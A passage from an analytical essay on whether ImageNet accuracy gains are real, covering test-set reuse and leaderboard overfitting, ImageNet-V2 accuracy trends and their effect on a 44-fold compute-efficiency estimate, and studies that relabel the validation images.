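The calculation assumes that researchers fix all the networks before seeing any scores. In practice, they read earlier results and build on whatever worked, and theory then gives a much weaker guarantee. For $k$ networks fixed in advance and $n$ test images, the largest error is of order $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, but if each choice can depend on earlier scores, it can reach order $\sqrt{k/n}$. As Dwork and colleagues put it, the test data needed then grows in proportion to the number of questions asked, rather than to its logarithm.

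*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that reaches this limit. Suppose a competition has hidden yes-or-no labels and reports the accuracy of every submission. The attacker submits random answer sheets without looking at the data. About half of them score slightly above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those and takes their majority vote on each label. The vote is more accurate than the individual sheets because their random errors largely cancel.

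With 4,000 labels and 1,000 random sheets, the majority vote should score about 61%, and the best single sheet a little under 53%. With 4,000 sheets, the vote should reach about 71%. On new data, each would be right half the time. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 scored labels and 8,000 unscored ones, and the final submission did well only on the scored ones. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to inflate the score.

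Honest researchers don't work like this, and anyone who wanted to cheat could use the public labels of ImageNet's validation images instead. But the attack shows that counting submissions isn't enough to rule out serious overfitting. Any explanation of ImageNet's good record has to include how researchers choose their networks.

### Why practice stays far from the worst case

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to protect competitions against such attacks. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of two points, accuracy can set a new record at most 50 times, regardless of the number of submissions. Participants therefore learn very little about the hidden labels, and the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow the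 Ladder without knowing it. If they use the test set only to check whether a new method clearly beats the previous best, they get the same protection.

Recht and colleagues consider this a possible reason for their ImageNet result, but it can't account for the size of the effect. For a million submissions and 50,000 test images, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees only that the published best score is within about 11 points of the true value. The guarantee also assumes a single shared record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, because each account has its own record to beat. Laboratories that compare unpublished experiments with their own previous best look somewhat like separate accounts.

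The Ladder explanation is also weaker when developers see more than one score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks that score models on several criteria and let users choose the weights. A submission that isn't the best overall may be the best under some weighting, so many more submissions can set a record and reveal something about the test data. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size still grows with $\log k$. If the number of criteria also grows in proportion to $\log k$, the required size reaches order $\sqrt{k}$ even with the best possible safeguards, the same as for adaptive questions in general.

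Allouah and Duchi also attacked four benchmarks for language models. They made random rules for choosing which of two models answers each question, and combined the successful rules by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw the task-by-task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. Averaged over the benchmarks, the final combination ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, the figure was 49%. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has this problem.

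ImageNet papers mostly compete on one or two headline numbers, which is close to the case the Ladder covers. But with public labels, developers could also check accuracy on each of the 1,000 categories or on single images, so the Ladder seems at best a partial explanation for ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites Moritz Hardt's 2026 book on benchmarks for the point that adaptive choices don't always invalidate test scores, and adds that the guaranteed margins of error may become much wider.

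Another explanation is that the networks make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet networks in pairs. On average, two networks were both right or both wrong on 85% of the test images, while networks with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would match on only 62%. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%. When networks share mistakes, a test set that happens to be easy for them raises all their scores together, so picking the highest scorer inflates its score less. If every pair among the million networks in the earlier example matched on 85% of images, the winner's inflation would fall from 0.9 to about 0.6 points.

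Mania and colleagues calculate that this similarity lets ImageNet safely test about four times as many networks. The number rises to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that every network gets the easy images right and that their mistakes on the rest are independent. Both figures apply to networks fixed in advance. If researchers instead choose networks based on earlier test scores, the count must include every network they might have built had the scores been different, which Mania and colleagues note could easily exceed 100 million. Similarity still helps then, but how much depends on how alike all those possible networks are.

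ImageNet's large number of classes may also limit overfitting from test set reuse. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that overfitting becomes harder as the number of classes rises. The majority-vote attack relies on chance differences in score between random answer sheets. On 50,000 images, the standard deviation of these scores is 0.22 points with two classes but only 0.014 points with 1,000. However, the theory assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the labels. A developer with a decent classifier can often narrow an image down to two or three plausible classes, which removes much of the protection.

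Recht and colleagues say their results give little reason to prefer the Ladder explanation over one based on a limited range of models. The explanations are compatible, and none of them gives a reliable estimate of how much test set reuse has inflated ImageNet scores.

### Evidence from Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner test for adaptive overfitting than ImageNet-V2. It usually splits a competition's test data at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their public score after each submission, but the private scores stay hidden until the end. Because the split is random, neither part is systematically harder, so a consistent gap between public and private scores would point to adaptive overfitting. The gap would appear even if overfitting affected all submissions equally, whereas researchers using ImageNet-V2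 can't distinguish such a uniform penalty from the effect of harder images.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, focusing on the 34 scored by plain accuracy. In all but one of these, public and private accuracy rose together and stayed nearly equal. In the exception, the organizers confirmed that the public/private split wasn't properly random.

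Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10%. In the four competitions with the most submissions (up to 35,247), the two scores differed by about one point at most. Public scores were too high in one competition, as expected from overfitting, but too low in another. Across all 34 competitions, the average gap was usually within two points and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, and each had either a faulty split or very little independent test data. In one of them, the 4,000 test examples came from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, which is a fifth of the size of ImageNet's validation set.

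A stricter analysis did find traces of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as those observed. In most of the four largest competitions, large gaps were more common than expected by chance, especially among the top submissions. But the calculation ignores that many submissions use the same software, which makes their results correlated. The test sets are also so large that even a tiny gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

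Dwork and colleagues had earlier cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting, referring to blog posts and forum discussions. Participants often change places when the private scores appear, but Roelofs and colleagues point out that this can happen without overfitting, because small random differences can reorder teams with nearly equal scores. Their survey is better evidence than those posts, but it may not fully apply to ImageNet, where the labels were public and no deadline ended the reuse.

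### Training recipes tuned on ImageNet

Developers tune training recipes as well as network designs. A recipe includes the length of training, the learning rate schedule and the distortions applied to training images to add variety. Recipes could overfit to the original test set even if designs didn't.

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, searched for better ways to train ResNet-50 without changing the network. PyTorch's version scores 76.1% on the original test set. Their recipes of 100, 300 and 600 epochs scored 78.1%, 79.8% and 80.4% on that set, and 66.1%, 67.9% and 68.7% on ImageNet-V2. The longest recipe beat the shortest by 2.3 points on the original images and 2.6 on the new ones. All three ImageNet-V2 results are 0.3 to 0.5 points below the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to older networks. This gap could reflect slight overfitting, but it could easily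 be due to chance. When Wightman and colleagues retrained the 300-epoch version with 100 random seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points on the original images and 0.23 on ImageNet-V2.

In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) report stronger signs of overfitting in Noisy Student, a recipe that trains EfficientNets with 300 million extra unlabeled images. They suspected overfitting because computer search had produced the EfficientNet design and the recipe's developers had used the ImageNet validation images to filter the extra data. An EfficientNet-B3 trained with Noisy Student matched another network, FixResNeXt-101, on the original test set but scored 73.9% on ImageNet-V2, compared with 74.6% for FixResNeXt-101. They found the same pattern in other comparisons and concluded that Noisy Student overfits.

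The rival was trained on a different and larger collection of extra images, which may have prepared it better for new photographs, so overfitting isn't the only possible cause. EfficientNet-B3 also did slightly better on ImageNet-V2 than the trend line from older networks predicts. It scored 84.1% on the original images, which corresponds to 73.2% on that line. Overfitting may have reduced the benefit it got from the extra data, but this comparison can't show by how much.

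Touvron and colleagues also tested their own change to the training recipe, FixRes, which briefly retrains a network's last layers at the image size used for testing. The table shows how much it improved EfficientNets trained without extra data.

| Network | Gain on original test set (points) | Gain on ImageNet-V2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
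| EfficientNet-B2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| EfficientNet-B8 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Every gain of at least 0.4 points was larger on ImageNet-V2 than on the original test set. Gains of 0.1 or 0.2 points vanished or reversed, but changes that small are within the noise of a 10,000-image test set. A published ImageNet improvement of a tenth of a point is therefore weak evidence that a model is better, though an improvement of a point or more is usually real.

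In the same experiments, EfficientNet-B0, the network at the end of the 44-fold efficiency trend, scored 77.6% on the original test set and 65.5% on ImageNet-V2 before FixRes, a drop of 12.1 points. Inception v3, an older hand-designed network, scored 78.0% on the original test set and dropped 11.9 points. The computer search that produced EfficientNet-B0's design therefore doesn't seem to have tied it unusually closely to the original images. The efficiency study used the same design but a different training recipe.

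## When a new test set leaves the compute ratio unchanged

AlexNet and EfficientNet-B0 each lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, but this does not necessarily shrink the 44-fold efficiency gain between them. The compute ratio depends only on when each newer network matches AlexNet's accuracy during training, and a harder test set can lower every score without changing when that happens.

### The argument

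Write $A$ for a network's accuracy on the original test set and $A'$ for its accuracy on the new one. The argument has four premises:

- The new accuracy depends only on the original accuracy, so $A' = g(A)$, with the same function $g$ for old and new designs.
- The function $g$ is increasing, so a higher original accuracy always means a higher new accuracy.
- The same function holds for networks that are only partway through training.
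- The threshold moves with the reference network. If AlexNet scores $t$ on the original test set, the threshold on the new one is AlexNet's score there, $g(t)$.

It follows that, for any network at any point in training,

$$g(A) \ge g(t) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad A \ge t$$

Every network therefore reaches the new threshold at the same point in training as the old one. Each network needs the same compute to reach either threshold, so the compute ratio is the same on both test sets.

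AlexNet scores 56.5% on the original images and 44.0% on ImageNet-V2. EfficientNet-b0 catches up with AlexNet on the original images in its fourth epoch. If the premises hold, it also reaches 44.0% on ImageNet-V2 in that epoch, so matching AlexNet takes 6 petaFLOPs of training compute on either test set, compared with 266 for AlexNet itself. The result would be the same whether every network had lost 2 points or 30 on the new test set.

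The cause of the drop doesn't affect the compute ratio either. Even if years of tuning had inflated every network's original score by the same amount, the ratio would stay the same, provided the inflation also applied to partly trained networks, because each network would still match AlexNet's accuracy at the same point in its training.

The argument also applies to the rate at which better methods substitute for compute in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. If two networks with equal accuracy on the original test set also have equal accuracy on the new one, the rate is the same for both sets.

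### Why one function might fit every network

The evidence for such a function comes from plotting many networks' accuracy on one test set against their accuracy on another. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) did this for more than 3,000 trained models and a range of image collections. For many pairs of test sets, the points fall close to a straight line, called the linear trend. A network's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on the new test set lies above or below that line.

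The line is straightest on the probit scale, $\Phi^{-1}(A)$. Accuracy in plain percentages can't follow a steep line over a wide range, because it stops at 0 and 100. For example, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted in plain percentages predicts 3% on ImageNet-V2 for their weakest model, a small version of Fisher vectors that scores 21.2% on the original images. The model actually scores 15.0% on ImageNet-V2.

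Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted a line on the probit scale to 50 pretrained ImageNet networks:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A') = 0.946\,\Phi^{-1}(A) - 0.309$$

For the small Fisher vector model, this line gives 14.3%, less than a point from the measured value.

One possible explanation for the straight line is the skill-and-difficulty model from Recht and colleagues, in which a network of skill $s$ has accuracy $\Phi\big((s-\mu)/\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}\big)$ on images whose difficulty has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

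Now take two test sets, with difficulties $(\mu_1, \sigma_1^2)$ and $(\mu_2, \sigma_2^2)$. The network brings the same skill to both, so we can solve the first accuracy for $s$ and substitute it into the second:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_2) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+1}{\sigma_2^2+1}}\;\Phi^{-1}(A_1) + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

This is a straight line on the probit scale. Its slope depends on how much the images in each set vary in difficulty, and its intercept on how much harder one set is than the other. Under this model, the slope of 0.946 means the ImageNet-V2 images vary slightly more in difficulty than the original ones, and the negative intercept means they are harder on average. If the model were exactly right, a compute ratio would compare the compute two designs need to reach AlexNet's skill, and changing the test images couldn't affect it.

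The doubtful assumption is that a single number can describe a network's skill. Two networks with the same overall accuracy could be good at different things, such as dogs and tools, and a test set with more dogs would then give them different scores. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) found that accuracy on the ImageNet-V2 dog images alone still correlates strongly with overall ImageNet accuracy, so networks seem to improve on dogs and on everything else together.

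Miller and colleagues propose another model, which explains why a shift might affect all networks alike. It has two classes of data points, each a round cloud in a space with $d$ dimensions. Moving to the new test set rescales the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and also adds a displacement of size $\beta$ in a random direction. For any linear classifier that doesn't depend on this direction, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

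$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(A') - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction the classifier relies on, so the displacement hardly matters. The right-hand side shrinks as $d$ grows, which leaves a straight line. The model doesn't reproduce the ImageNet-V2 line, since its own line has no intercept and ImageNet has a thousand classes, but it suggests when to expect exceptions. A network trained on extra data could lie above the line if it has learned something about the direction of the shift.

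### Whether old and new designs share the trend

For ImageNet-V2, Miller and colleagues fitted the line to 219 models trained on ImageNet and found an $R^2$ of 0.996, so the line accounts for 99.6% of the variance in the new scores on the probit scale. The typical distance from the line is about 6% of the overall spread. In plain percentages, the fit is a little worse ($R^2$ = 0.98). *Deconstructing Distributions* repeated the comparison and also found that a simple increasing function describes it well. The argument requires only that the function be increasing, because a curved function would preserve the compute ratio just as well as a straight one.

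However, $R^2$ can be high despite small departures from the line, because the networks cover such a wide range of accuracy. The designs that held the efficiency record are more informative. The table compares their ImageNet-V2 scores with the line from Baek and colleagues and includes three other networks for reference. The EfficientNet-B0 scores come from Touvron and colleagues and the rest from Recht and colleagues.

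| Network | Original test set (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | Predicted by the line (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 43.9 | +0.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8 | 56.6 | 57.2 | −0.6 |
| MobileNet v1 | 71.0 | 57.4 | 58.5 | −1.1 |
| VGG-19 | 71.0 | 58.6 | 58.5 | +0.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | +0.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.6 | 65.5 | 65.9 | −0.4 |
| PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 0.0 |

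All three later record holders in the table are slightly below the line. MobileNet v1 is the clearest case, since VGG-19 has the same original accuracy and does 1.2 points better on the new images. This could mean designs built to save compute lose a little more accuracy on new photographs. But there are only three such networks, and the differences are small for a test set of 10,000 images. Even the 95% confidence intervals for MobileNet v1 and VGG-19 overlap.

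These figures are top-1 accuracies, but Hernandez and Brown set their thresholds in top-5 accuracy, where the pattern looks similar. Six networks in the list from Recht and colleagues have a top-5 accuracy of 92.8% or 92.9% on the original images, which is about Hernandez and Brown's second threshold. On ImageNet-V2, these networks score between 84.4% and 85.2%, so they are still within one percentage point of each other.

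Networks trained on other data are an exception. Miller and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Both score around 60% on the original test set and lie clearly above the trend line. This doesn't affect the 44-fold figure, because every network behind it was trained only on ImageNet's training images. It matters more for Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, because their sample includes networks trained on much larger collections. Even for networks trained only on ImageNet, the trend weakens or splits on some test sets other than ImageNet-V2.

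### Networks stopped early in training

Most of this evidence concerns fully trained networks, but the efficiency study compares networks at different stages of training. AlexNet has completed all 90 of its epochs, while EfficientNet-b0 has completed only the four it needs to meet the threshold. The argument therefore holds only if a strong design that has barely begun training does as well on new images as a weak design that has finished.

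A network isn't guaranteed to fall on the line relating original accuracy to new accuracy. Miller and colleagues show that replacing some of a good network's answers with random guesses easily moves it off the line. If PNASNet guessed at random on 32% of images, its original accuracy would fall from 82.9% to 56.5%, the same as AlexNet's. On ImageNet-V2, it would score 49.2%, about five points better than AlexNet. If a partly trained network resembled this mixture, with reliable answers on some images and random guesses on the rest, it would match AlexNet earlier in training on the new images than on the old ones, and the compute ratio would be higher than 44.

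Training doesn't seem to work that way on other image collections. Miller and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and tested them after every epoch. The networks moved along the line as they learned, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. Networks trained on as little as 2% of the images fell on the same line. The researchers found the same pattern when they tracked ResNets through 70 epochs of training on satellite photographs.

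*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) similarly reports that AlexNet, three ResNets and a VGG network showed no effective robustness at any point when trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights. It also reports ImageNet-V2 results after each epoch of ImageNet training for networks pretrained on JFT, a much larger Google image collection. These networks gained effective robustness and then lost much of it. The networks in the efficiency study were trained from scratch, so they did not have this advantage to begin with.

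The evidence is weaker for networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. Miller and colleagues added many low-accuracy ResNets to their ImageNet collection, some trained for fewer epochs and some on fewer images. They report that low-accuracy models lie relatively near the ImageNet-V2 line, which they fitted only to standard networks. They don't make clear whether those models include the partly trained ResNets or only simpler methods such as nearest neighbors. The premise about partial training is therefore plausible for ImageNet, but it has weaker support than the premise about old and new designs.

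### If the threshold stays at 56.5%

In this argument, the threshold drops to AlexNet's new score. One could instead keep it at 56.5% and measure how much compute each design needs to classify 56.5% of the ImageNet-V2 images correctly. That is also reasonable, but it requires a better network, since 56.5% on ImageNet-V2 corresponds to about 69% on the original test set on either the plain line or the probit line.

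AlexNet can't meet that standard. Its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 had almost stopped rising by the end of training, at 44.0%, so we have no measured compute figure to use in the ratio. The formula from Erdil and Besiroglu implies that going from 56.5% to 69% with 2012 methods and data would take about 150 times as much compute, spent on a larger network. Any ratio based on this figure would be much higher than 44, but the increase would come from the harder target. Requiring 69% on the original images would have the same effect.

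The pace of progress is less sensitive to this choice. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given top-1 accuracy halves:

| Top-1 accuracy required (%) | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 7.72 |
| 70 | 7.46 |
| 80 | 6.71 |
| 84 | 5.35 |
| 88 | 0.67 |

They present these numbers as a warning that threshold measures can differ by a factor of ten. They reason that early designs may need almost unlimited compute to match the best recent networks, so a high threshold makes nearly all progress look algorithmic. But keeping the threshold at 56.5% on ImageNet-V2 only moves it from a little below 60% to about 69% on the original scale, and the halving time hardly changes over that range. Over seven years, a halving time of 7.72 months reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1,900, and one of 7.46 months by about 2,500. Both factors are far above 44 because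 the formula implies faster progress at every threshold, but they differ by a factor of only 1.3.

The steep fall at the bottom of the table also has a weak basis, because it depends on an improvement in the data factor that Erdil and Besiroglu couldn't distinguish from zero. In the formula, improvements to the compute factor alone would give a halving time of about eight months at every threshold. The halving times differ because the data factor also improves, though slowly. With AlexNet's data and the methods of 2012, the data factor caps accuracy at 86%. Close to that cap, a slightly higher data factor saves a great deal of compute. An accuracy of 88% is above the cap, so at first no amount of compute is enough to reach it.

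In their rough check at ResNet-50's accuracy, Hernandez and Brown likewise found almost the same pace as at AlexNet's.

### What a departure from the trend would cost

The linear trend is close but not exact. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for standard networks trained on ImageNet, it predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2 to within one percentage point. To estimate how much such an error would change the compute ratio, we can work out how much extra compute raises accuracy by one point.

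The coefficients from Erdil and Besiroglu give a rough price. Doubling the compute raises $C$, the effective compute in their formula, by 0.107. With AlexNet's compute factor $\sigma(C)$ of 0.71 and data factor $\sigma(D)$ of 0.86, where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function, this raises accuracy by

$$\sigma(C)\,\big(1-\sigma(C)\big)\,\sigma(D) \times 0.107 \approx 0.71 \times 0.29 \times 0.86 \times 0.107 \approx 0.019$$

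Near AlexNet's accuracy, doubling compute therefore adds about 1.9 points. A network that falls one point short needs about half a doubling, or 1.4 times the compute, to catch up. A point on ImageNet-V2 is almost equivalent to a point on the original test set here, so no further conversion is needed.

The next table uses this conversion to show how the 44-fold gain would change if EfficientNet-b0 fell below the trend, relative to AlexNet, by the number of points shown. The calculation is a local approximation derived from the published coefficients, and Erdil and Besiroglu did not make it.

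| Shortfall (points) | Extra compute needed | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 44 |
| 0.5 | 1.2-fold | 37 |
| 1 | 1.4-fold | 30 |
| 2 | 2.1-fold | 21 |
| 5 | 6.3-fold | 7 |
| 10 | 39-fold | 1.1 |

Small departures from the line can change the ratio substantially. If AlexNet and EfficientNet-B0 were within one point of the line but on opposite sides, the ratio could range from 21 to 92. At full training, EfficientNet-B0 is 0.4 points below the line and AlexNet is 0.1 above it. If the gap were the same after four epochs, the ratio would be about 37. A shortfall of 1.2 points, the gap between MobileNet v1 and VGG-19, would reduce MobileNet's ratio from 11 to about 7.

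A shortfall of about 10 points would erase the gain. The approximation is less accurate over that distance, but the formula's full curve gives 9 to 11 points, depending on whether one moves up or down from AlexNet's level. The compute coefficient adds more uncertainty. Its published interval is 0.075 to 0.229, so a doubling of compute could be worth 0.9 to 2.8 points, and the shortfall needed to cancel the gain could be 5 to 15 points. Even the low end is more than four times MobileNet's distance from the line, which is the largest in the table of record holders.

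The formula also describes how accuracy varies between published networks, whereas the efficiency study follows single networks through training. EfficientNet-b0 would therefore probably need less extra compute to make up a shortfall than the formula implies. It went from random weights to AlexNet's level in four epochs, so it was most likely still gaining more than a point per epoch. One extra epoch would then make up a one-point shortfall, and the ratio would be 35 instead of 30. The gain would disappear only if EfficientNet-b0 took about 176 epochs to reach 44.0% on ImageNet-V2, which would be very slow for a design that scores 65.5% there when fully trained.

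A direct measurement would avoid both the formula and the assumption about partial training. It would involve retraining AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0, saving each network after every epoch, and recording when EfficientNet-b0 reaches AlexNet's final score on ImageNet-V2. Training both would take about 272 petaFLOPs by the efficiency study's count, and testing EfficientNet-b0 on the 10,000 new images would add only about 0.004 petaFLOPs per epoch.

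## Gains in predicting ImageNet's labels

ImageNet-V2 can reveal tuning to the original 50,000 photographs, but not tuning to ImageNet's labeling procedure, because Recht and colleagues copied that procedure. When a photograph has several correct names, a network that has learned which one the procedure usually assigns scores higher on both test sets. Several teams have therefore relabeled the original photographs and rescored the networks.

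### Pictures with more than one right answer

Each ImageNet picture has one label, which comes from the search that found the picture and isn't always for the most obvious object. Shankar and colleagues show a photograph labeled "picket fence" for the fence in the background, although a gown, a suit and a bow tie are in the foreground. Other pictures show one object that fits two categories. ImageNet has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and an African elephant with tusks also belongs in "tusker".

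Shankar and colleagues found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the validation images they reviewed. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* gives a range of 15% to 21%, and one recent count is as high as a third. The share depends on how small an object has to be before annotators ignore it.

Some photographs have two official labels. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found 797 validation images that also appear in the training set, all under a different label there. Of the training labels they could check, about two thirds were also correct. A ResNet-50 scored 26.9% on these images by the official validation labels and 80.1% when any valid label counted.

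Networks can learn which of several valid labels ImageNet is likely to use for a picture. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "desktop computer". Most pictures with this label also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are ImageNet categories too. Someone who recognized everything and picked one valid name at random would match the official label 29.9% of the time. VGG-16, a network from 2014, matches it 60.0% of the time, and Noisy Student 71.1%. Beyer and colleagues conclude that a significant fraction of progress on ImageNet came from exploiting such biases.

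The example doesn't quite establish that. A search for "desktop computer" mostly returns pictures whose main subject is the computer, so a network that only named the main subject would also beat a random guess. VGG-16 also had nearly three quarters of Noisy Student's advantage over chance, so most of this skill predates the gains in question.

### Rescoring old and new networks

Beyer and colleagues relabeled the whole validation set. For each image, they took candidate names from the predictions of six varied networks and added the original label. They kept the original label when all six networks predicted it, which left 24,889 images for people to judge. Five crowdworkers looked at each of these images, with up to eight candidate names at a time, and marked the names that applied. A statistical model then combined their answers, giving more weight to reliable workers. This produced accepted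 labels for 46,837 images. Beyer and colleagues dropped the other 3,163, which ended up with none. A network's top prediction counts as correct if it is among the accepted labels.

| Network | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.36 | 62.88 |
| VGG-16 | 71.56 | 79.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10 | 82.94 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.24 | 84.79 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.60 | 87.56 |
| BiT-L | 87.55 | 90.54 |
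| Noisy Student | 88.38 | 90.55 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, accuracy rose by 19.7 points on the old labels and 20.1 on the new ones. From ResNet-152 to Noisy Student, it rose by 10.1 points on the old labels but only 5.8 on the new ones. In the last step in the table, from BiT-L (a Google network trained on extra images) to Noisy Student, it rose by 0.83 points on the old labels and 0.01 on the new ones. Beyer and colleagues fitted one line to the weaker half of their networks and another to the stronger half. The slope fell from 0.86 to 0.51, so among the stronger networks, each extra point on the old labels came with about half a point on the new ones. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* reports a similar slope, 0.58, for 57 strong networks on relabeled ImageNet-V2 images.

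Some flattening is unavoidable, because a network that is right on 90% of images has little room to improve. But on the probit scale, which adjusts for this, the slope falls from about 1.13 between AlexNet and ResNet-50 to 0.69 between ResNet-152 and Noisy Student, so limited room for improvement can't fully explain the flattening.

Errors in the new labels could also contribute, since they penalize correct answers and limit the best scores. Results based on trained reviewers' labels are much more favorable. Shankar and colleagues had three people judge all 182,597 distinct predictions that 72 networks made on about 40,000 images. They found that accuracy on the original labels was almost perfectly linearly related to accuracy when images could have several correct labels, and that few networks changed rank.

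Their networks date from 2012 to 2018, so most predate the networks whose gains shrank most. But they also scored a few newer ones, including FixRes, which was trained on a billion Instagram pictures, on a sample of 1,000 images. FixRes leads ResNet-50 by 10.3 points on the original labels, 6.8 on the crowdworkers' labels and 11.3 on the reviewers' labels. Even allowing for the small sample, the two relabelings give clearly different estimates of how much of this gain is real. I trust the reviewers' labels more, because they had studied the categories for months and looked at each prediction individually.

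### What the best networks still get wrong

Vasudevan and colleagues examined the errors of ViT-3B, a very strong Google network with three billion parameters that scores 89.5% on the original labels. It made 676 apparent mistakes on the roughly 20,000 images that Shankar and colleagues had relabeled. A panel of five reviewed them all, discussing any disagreements, and found that 298 were not clear mistakes. Often the predicted label was valid but nobody had listed it. In one case, the network predicted "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labeled "dough".

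That left 378 mistakes. The panel rated about 40% of them as major, meaning that a person who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong. One was calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. ViT-3B's corrected accuracy was about 98%, compared with 84.8% for ResNet-50. This 13-point lead is close to the 13.5-point lead on the original labels, but it is somewhat inflated because the panel reviewed ViT-3B's mistakes and not ResNet-50's. With ViT-3B's score from before the review, 96.3%, the lead is still about 11.5 points.

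Gains can also look larger on corrected labels than on the original ones. Greedy Soups, another top network of 2022, scores 90.9% on the original labels, 1.4 points more than ViT-3B, or about 13% fewer errors. The panel reviewed both networks and counted 249 mistakes by Greedy Soups, about a third fewer than the 378 by ViT-3B. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, Shankar and colleagues had found that the best network of 2020 scored 95% and the best person above 99%. By 2022, Greedy Soups scored 98.8% on these categories, compared with 99.0% for the same person.

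The panel also checked 100 of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes on ImageNet-V2 and found that 47 were valid answers or had faulty labels, compared with 44% on the original test set. Repeating ImageNet's procedure to build the new set evidently reproduced its labeling problems at about the same rate.

### Audits from 2026

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled the validation set from scratch. Seven trained annotators, aided by suggestions from several AI models, drew boxes around the objects a person would notice immediately. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, that 33.3% of images have several correct labels, and that 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. They rescored recent models after excluding that last group.

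| Model | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | +5.1 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 86.7 | 89.0 | +2.3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1 | 88.2 | +1.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8 | 90.5 | +0.7 |
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | +0.1 |

(The changes were calculated from unrounded scores.) EVA-02 and the two EfficientNets were trained on ImageNet's labels. SigLIP 2 was trained on captioned web images, and GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose language model that also accepts images. The models that relied less on ImageNet's labels gained more from the correction, and SigLIP 2 overtook EfficientNetV2. Among the models trained on ImageNet, the ranking stayed the same but the gaps narrowed. EVA-02's lead over EfficientNetV2 fell from 4.3 to 3.2 points.

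An earlier study from the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), allows a more direct check for learned labeling habits. Its annotators relabeled 625 of the categories and found 2,972 images that contained at least one ImageNet object but not the one in the original label. According to the published scores, EVA-02 gave the original label or a synonym for about 61% of these images, while GPT-4o, an older language model, did so for 38%. The difference amounts to about two points of overall accuracy on the original labels.

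EVA-02 probably gained less than two points from learning the labeling procedure's tendencies. Wrong labels often name a lookalike, such as one desert viper for another, so a model can also match them by simply confusing the two. The annotators make mistakes too. When they reconsidered difficult images on which their answers had differed from GPT-4o's, they adopted or added its answer about half the time.

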